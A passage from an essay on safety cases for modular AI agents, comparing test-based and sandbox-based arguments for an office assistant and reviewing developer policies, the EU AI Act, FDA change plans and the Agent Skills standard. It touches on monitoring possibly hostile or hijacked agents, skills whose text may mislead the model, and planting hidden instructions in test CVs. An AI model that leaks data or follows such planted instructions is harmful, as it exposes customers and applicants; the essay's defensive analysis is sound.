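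*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows that an enforced contract's guarantee can hold even if the model is hostile or an attacker has hijacked it. The guarantee assumes that the monitor can observe every relevant effect of the agent's actions, which may well be false for a skill whose scripts run outside the sandbox.

### Certificates that depend on what else is present

The farm machinery industry faced a similar problem. A baler, which rolls cut grass or straw into bales, can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. Manufacturers can't test every baler with every tractor, so early products worked only in fixed pairs. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, describe conditional safety certificates as a way to address this.

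Independent experts or an authorised body check the safety argument for one machine and issue a certificate with several guarantees, ranked from strongest to weakest. Every guarantee except the weakest has conditions that nobody can check until the machines are connected. Some conditions are demands on the other machines, and others are "runtime evidence", such as a GPS reading that shows whether there are houses nearby. When a farmer connects the machines, they evaluate the conditions automatically, starting with the machines that depend on no others. In the baler example, the strongest guarantee allows full automation anywhere, and the next allows it only in certain areas. The weakest permits very little, and under it the baler can't start the tractor from standstill.

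A certificate for the office assistant's sender skill could work the same way. Let N be true if the harness restricts network access to the three suppliers' sites, and let R be true if the assistant has read a customer record in the current session.

| Level | What the skill may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place orders with free-text comments | N and not R |
| 2 | Place orders made up only of product codes and quantities | N |
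| 3 | Draft an order for an employee to send | None |

If the assistant opens the customer list during a task, R becomes true and the harness removes the comment field. The assistant can still place orders, and nobody has to revise the certificate.

The method requires every condition to have a yes-or-no answer and a standard meaning across the industry. The harness can check which files the assistant has opened and which addresses it can reach, but no comparable check can establish that another skill's text won't mislead the model. Conditional certificates are therefore much better suited to the limits around a skill than to its instructions. They are also expensive, because experts have to check the argument behind each one, and few authors of free public skills are likely to pay for that.

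### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Conditional certificates are one way to move part of the safety assessment to runtime, when, as *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) notes, the necessary information about the system's current state is available. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, takes a more general approach and suggests writing the safety case as a theorem:

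A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A safety case can show that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the system S satisfies the requirement R. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, software can monitor some of them while the system runs. A false assumption doesn't always mean danger, so the response can range from a log entry to an immediate repair.

Some assumptions are very hard to monitor. In 2005, a unit that supplied motion data to a Boeing 777's autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed there would be at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft moved violently several times near Perth, Australia. Rushby explains that the software couldn't have checked this assumption directly, because faulty sensors are often hard to identify. For an agent, it is easy to check with a hash that a skill is the approved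 version, but checking that nothing in the skill will mislead the model is as hard as checking the accelerometers was.

What engineers monitor also matters. In another incident in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A computer had issued the right commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. Checking the computer's own requirements would have missed this problem, but checking the fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines could have caught it. The company should likewise check whether customer records are leaving its network, not only whether each skill's steps ran correctly.

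Monitoring can guarantee only that a specified bad event doesn't happen, not that a good one eventually will, unless there is a deadline, such as a rule that the fuel pumps must run at least once an hour. An automatic response can also make things worse. In 1997, software on an American Airlines flight classified the plane's rapid roll as implausible and reset the display system. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it. If a monitor stops the office assistant during a payroll run, some employees might not get paid, so the company has to plan how to stop a task safely.

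Runtime certification has the same difficulty with natural language as contracts and certificates do, but it can treat the skill as part of the system, S, and keep it fixed. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent can't change a skill once it has loaded it. If it tries, a person decides whether to approve the change, and an approved change creates a new version that must be verified before the next session. This prevents the agent from rewriting a skill after someone has checked it, though it doesn't prove that the skill is safe. The agent's memory can also change its behaviour, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends saving checkpoints so that developers can restore an earlier state.

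### Two safety cases for the office assistant

Suppose the company wants to show that its office assistant cannot send customer records outside the company. It could base the safety case on tests or on enforced limits.

In the version based on tests, the assistant can load the file reader and the sender in the same session:

- **Claim:** The assistant cannot send customer records outside the company.
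- **Argument:** It sent none in realistic tests, so it will send none in use.
- **Evidence:** The IT staff ran 600 requests with both skills available, and no customer record left the company.
- **Assumptions:** The requests resemble real ones, and the model, harness, environment and available modules are the same as in the tests.

This evidence is too weak to support the claim even before anyone adds a module. After 600 runs without a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is about 0.5%, which would allow about five leaks a day if the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day.

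In the other version, the company runs the two skills in separate sessions that share no files or memory. Office sessions can read the shared drive but can't connect to anything outside the company. Ordering sessions can reach the three suppliers' sites but can't read the drive. An employee starts each ordering session by filling in a form that accepts only product codes and quantities.

- **Claim:** The assistant cannot send customer records outside the company.
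- **Argument:** To send a record, a session needs both access to the record and a route out. No session has both.
- **Evidence for office sessions:** The sandbox settings block all outside addresses. The staff tried to get a fake record out with a script, a web tool and a shell command, and every attempt failed.
- **Evidence for ordering sessions:** The settings show that the shared drive isn't connected, and the form rejected free text in tests.
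- **Assumptions:** All modules run inside the sandbox. Only the IT staff can change its settings. Customer records exist only on the shared drive. The base model runs on the company's own servers.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If the vendor hosts the model, every customer record the assistant reads leaves the company as part of the model's input.

Lee and colleagues call the first version's reasoning inductive, because it generalises from observed cases, and the second's deductive, because the claim follows if the premises are true. Tests still matter in the second version, but they check whether the sandbox works rather than how the model tends to behave.

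The company now considers four new modules:

| New module | Case based on tests | Case based on limits |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only guide to the company's writing style | Needs new tests, because text can change the agent's behaviour | Holds |
| A translation skill with a script that uploads documents to an online service | Fails if an employee asks for a translation of the customer list | Holds, because the sandbox blocks the upload |
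| A calendar tool on an outside server that the harness contacts directly | Needs new tests, and may fail | Fails, because the tool doesn't run inside the sandbox |
| An ordering guide with a reference file of customers' delivery addresses | Needs new tests, and may fail | Fails, because ordering sessions now contain customer records |

The case based on limits still holds for the first two modules without any new tests of the assistant. It fails for the other two because each breaks a written assumption, which makes the reason easy to find. The IT staff can check for both problems before installation by asking where the module runs and searching its files for customer data. The case based on tests has no such check, since the staff would have to run the assistant again to learn how a module affects its behaviour.

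The limits stop the translation skill from working, so employees may well ask the IT staff to unblock the translation service. If the staff agree, the argument fails, because office sessions would then have both the customer records and a way to send data out. The staff could install a translation program on the company's own servers instead. Unblocking the service requires them to change a setting, so they have a clear opportunity to reconsider the safety case first.

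The company can add indicators of whether the assumptions hold. Every night, a program could try to send a fake customer record out of an office session and raise an alarm if it succeeds. The company could also add a fake customer with a working email address to the list. A message to that address would be a lagging indicator that the list had leaked, though it wouldn't show whether the assistant was responsible.

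### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety engineering researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. Developers test the model, find no unacceptable behaviour and conclude that it is safe. In aerospace, by contrast, engineers justify a design with the decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from those that remain, and record what risk is left and who accepted it.

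They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They object that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence and gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

The main criticism seems right, and it is a reason to prefer limits to tests for the office assistant. Separating the sessions removes a hazard by design, whereas the 600 test requests only check for it in a finished system. The criticism is less fair to Goemans and colleagues, because their template does cover monitoring and revision after release. Feakins and colleagues also offer a sample case covering deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its evidence comes from existing research on many different systems, so it shows how such a case could be organised but not whether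 a developer could complete one for a real model.

Another objection is that a safety case loses its meaning if people keep revising it. Denney and colleagues describe the traditional view that arguments "should not be frequently updated", since an argument that needs correcting after the system enters service was invalid from the start. Revision does carry this risk. Suppose the assistant breaches the limit on blocked transfers after the company installs a popular skill. If the manager who wanted the skill can raise the limit, no result could count against the assistant.

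The company should decide in advance which parts of the safety case may change. Denney and colleagues likewise say that engineers must define what they update, when and how often. The company could let software update the module list and the latest test results automatically, but keep the main claim and the thresholds fixed. Only someone with no stake in the new skill could approve a change to an assumption, and the assistant would run without the skill until that person approved the change. Under these rules, the safety case can change every week and still require the company to give up a skill that people want. A case that stays the same while the system changes can't do this, because it describes a system that no longer exists.

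The basis of the safety case also affects how often people have to revise it. If the company adds 50 modules a year and repeats its 600 tests for each, it has to run 30,000 tests a year, even without testing combinations of modules. The case based on limits needs a new argument only when a module breaks one of its assumptions. If that happens every week, the company has probably allowed too many exceptions to its limits.

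## Who must test again when modules change

In the last example, the company's IT staff decided when a new module needed more tests. Developers' policies and the law also set conditions for testing again, but these mostly concern changes to a model or a product, and adding a skill may not count as either. Responsibility is also hard to assign because nobody sees the whole composed system.

### What each party can see and control

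| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results and, if it hosts the model, the text that customers send | The weights, safety training and filters |
| Harness maker | How modules load, plus any logs that customers share | Permission checks, version checks and default settings |
| Module author | The module's files, but usually not the agents that load it | The module's content and updates |
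| Registry | Every listed module, its versions and its install count | Scanning, warnings and removal |
| Deploying organisation | Its own library, files, settings and logs | Which modules the agent may load, and with what access |
| User | The request, the result and any approval prompts | Approvals and, on some platforms, installation |

One organisation often has several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude, makes Claude Code and writes some skills.

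The developer and the deploying organisation are suited to different tests. The developer can test a version of the model that rarely refuses and hire weapons experts to judge its answers, which few deploying organisations could do. But the deploying organisation is better placed to check whether the assistant can leak payroll data, because it knows what is on its shared drive and which skills its staff have recently installed, and the developer doesn't.

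### When AI developers evaluate again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out when each company assesses its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. None of them lists adding a new skill or a third-party tool as a trigger for an assessment.

| Company | Main triggers for a new assessment | Could a new tool or skill count? |
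|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report on all its public models every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Only indirectly, through the regular report |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how it deploys a model | Yes, if OpenAI adds it and the change is significant |
| Google | A new frontier model, or a new version with materially greater capabilities | Probably not, if the weights stay the same |

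OpenAI's policy comes closest to covering modules. It lists "significant new features" as an example of a change that calls for a new assessment if the existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Some of its danger thresholds also describe a composed system. One concerns a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so a new tool could in principle push a model past that threshold. But the policy covers OpenAI's own deployments, which don't clearly include a skill that a customer downloads from a registry. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

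Google checks for a material change in capability when it finishes a round of further training. Loading a skill involves no training, so it wouldn't prompt this check. Google tries to test models with the kinds of software people are likely to build around them. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its danger levels, in case a model reaches a danger level before the next assessment. Google bases this safety margin on the general speed of AI progress, not on measurements of what modules add.

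Anthropic used to have a more explicit rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required a full reassessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. These included better prompting and agent scaffolding, so the rule could apply to a model whose weights hadn't changed. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. It also had to argue that widely accessible enhancements were unlikely to take the model past a threshold unless they advanced surprisingly fast.

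A rewrite in February 2026 replaced this rule with the regular reports. Since these cover every public model, they could account for what new modules add, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat its tests with the latest modules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. Developers can publish hundreds of thousands of skills in that time.

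OpenAI treats any single test "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in real use. That is the right way to read a score measured with a limited set of modules, but it doesn't determine when the company should test again. A developer could add a rule that it will retest within 30 days if a public module raises the score on a dangerous task by more than the margin in the last report. Someone would have to look for such modules, and registries could help by reporting the most popular new ones in areas such as cybersecurity.

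### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants. The provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. In the text published in 2024, a change made after that point is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

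1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

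Suppose a vendor sells a system for ranking job applicants, along with 20 skills for different professions, and tested all the skills in the original assessment. A customer who loads the nursing skill is making a planned change. If the customer instead downloads one from outside this set that gives more weight to unbroken employment, the change is unplanned and could make the rankings less fair to parents who took time off, so it is probably a substantial modification.

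It is less clear what happens if the vendor's documentation lets customers add any skill they like. The vendor has foreseen that customers will add skills, but it can't have assessed what those skills do. If this permission were enough, a provider could avoid every future reassessment by including it in the documentation. The Act's introductory text describes the exception for learning systems as covering changes that the provider has determined in advance and assessed, which suggests that a blanket permission wouldn't qualify.

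The duty to reassess can move from one organisation to another. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider generally has to cooperate with the new one, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

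The developer of a free skill usually has few duties to the new provider. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but it exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The new provider may therefore have to document a skill whose developer has no duty to answer its questions.

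### What the Code of Practice covers

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Loading a skill wouldn't make the company the model's provider, because it uses no training compute. Training a typical weight adapter uses far less than a third.

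The Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should consider what software people may integrate a model into, and test the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use. After release, they should gather evidence from sources such as user feedback, public forums and software repositories. If they run their own products on the model, they should also monitor it in those products.

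OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one developer applies the Code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes capabilities, a serious incident, and uses of the model or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

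The examples don't include customers' integrations, but the general condition could cover them. If a popular outside skill made a model much better at hacking, OpenAI would have reason to revise its report once it learned of the skill, but whether it learned in time would depend on its monitoring.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

An amending law adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

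| Rules | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Systems with a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The duty to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification is not yet in force. It was postponed partly because technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers, but the Code of Practice gives developers no such presumption.

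### Changes that medical regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed process for planned changes. A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

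Suppose a company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and expects to adapt it to new scanners. Its plan would have three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from two new scanners. The device has to keep its intended use.
2. **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. For example, the new version must find at least as many strokes as the old one on scans that it never saw in training.
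3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer doesn't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which often require a new application.

An open skill registry lacks most of the conditions that make this work. One manufacturer designs, tests and releases every change to its device, whereas thousands of unconnected authors add skills to a registry, and nobody can describe next month's skills in advance. With three optional changes, the device has only eight possible versions, including the original, so the manufacturer could test them all. The stroke software also has one narrow task with a measurable error rate, while no single test would show that a new skill is acceptable for a general office agent.

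The method suits a private library better. For its invoice-matching skill, the company could write this plan:

- The IT staff may update supplier names and matching rules. New scripts, tools and network addresses fall outside the plan.
- A new version must match at least as many of 200 saved invoices as the old one and approve none of 300 fake ones.
- The staff repeat both tests with the other skills that the assistant often loads alongside it.
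- If a version fails, the harness keeps the old one.

By the 3/n rule, a pass would put an upper bound of about 1% on the approval rate for fakes like these. The plan also saves the staff from arguing about every update.

### What the Agent Skills standard leaves to others

The Agent Skills format now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain it as individuals. When Anthropic donated the format in October 2026, it proposed a roadmap with versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write or install skills.

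Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*, notes that the specification had no version number at the time of the donation and that Anthropic gave no timetable for these plans. A related format, Agent Plugins, packages skills together with MCP servers and has its own steering committee, with members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Agent Plugins uses the SKILL.md format, so the foundation's decisions about skills will also affect plugins, but the foundation doesn't control the rest of the package.

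Versioned releases would help harness makers state which edition of the format they support, but they wouldn't give each skill a version or stop an author from changing a skill without notice. The project's validation program checks that a skill's header and name follow the format, so a malicious skill can pass. The proposed security guidance could recommend pinning and change notices, but it wouldn't oblige a registry to scan skills or a company to repeat its tests. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took on OpenSandbox, a platform for running agents' code in isolation, but each company still has to choose its own limits.

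The maintainers could make re-testing easier without deciding who has to do it. They could require each skill to have fields listing its version and the network addresses it uses, so that a company's software could spot an update that needs attention. The software would still have to compare the files themselves, because an author could change a skill without updating those fields.

### One skill under all these rules

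Suppose the company is in the EU, and a personnel manager there finds a free skill that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The IT staff have approved the office assistant for finding files and placing orders. They scan the skill, find nothing malicious and install it in December 2026.

| Rule | Does installing the skill require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | No. The weights are the same, and ranking applicants isn't one of the severe risks they cover. |
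| Code of Practice | No. The skill is very unlikely to change the model developer's case for accepting large-scale risks. |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet. The company has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, which would make it the provider once the rules apply in December 2027. |
| A change plan like the FDA's | Yes, because a plan for finding files and placing orders wouldn't include ranking people. |
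| Agent Skills standard | No. The skill only has to follow the format. |

No AI-specific rule in force therefore requires anyone to test the assistant again, although data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to how the company treats applicants. Even after the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the assistant may be exempt, because the 2024 text of the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A major update to the skill in 2028 could then trigger duties that the original installation didn't.

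Whether the Act requires a reassessment depends heavily on purpose, so the legal category is a poor guide to whether a module can leak data. Matching invoices isn't a high-risk use, so the Act wouldn't require a reassessment even if the invoice skill could read every file on the shared drive.

The company has good reasons to test the CV skill anyway. Staff could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or a gap in employment, and compare the rankings. They should also plant hidden instructions in some test CVs, because the assistant will now read documents from strangers. Separating office sessions from the network would still keep customer records inside the company, but it wouldn't stop an applicant from manipulating the ranking.

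The company can't do all of this alone. It needs the harness maker to verify that the installed files match the version it tested, and the registry to warn it if someone later reports the skill. It also needs the model vendor to give notice before changing or retiring a model, since the same skill can behave quite differently with another model. The company can ask for this in its contract with the vendor. It has no contract with the skill's author, but it can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the skill and testing any update before installing it.
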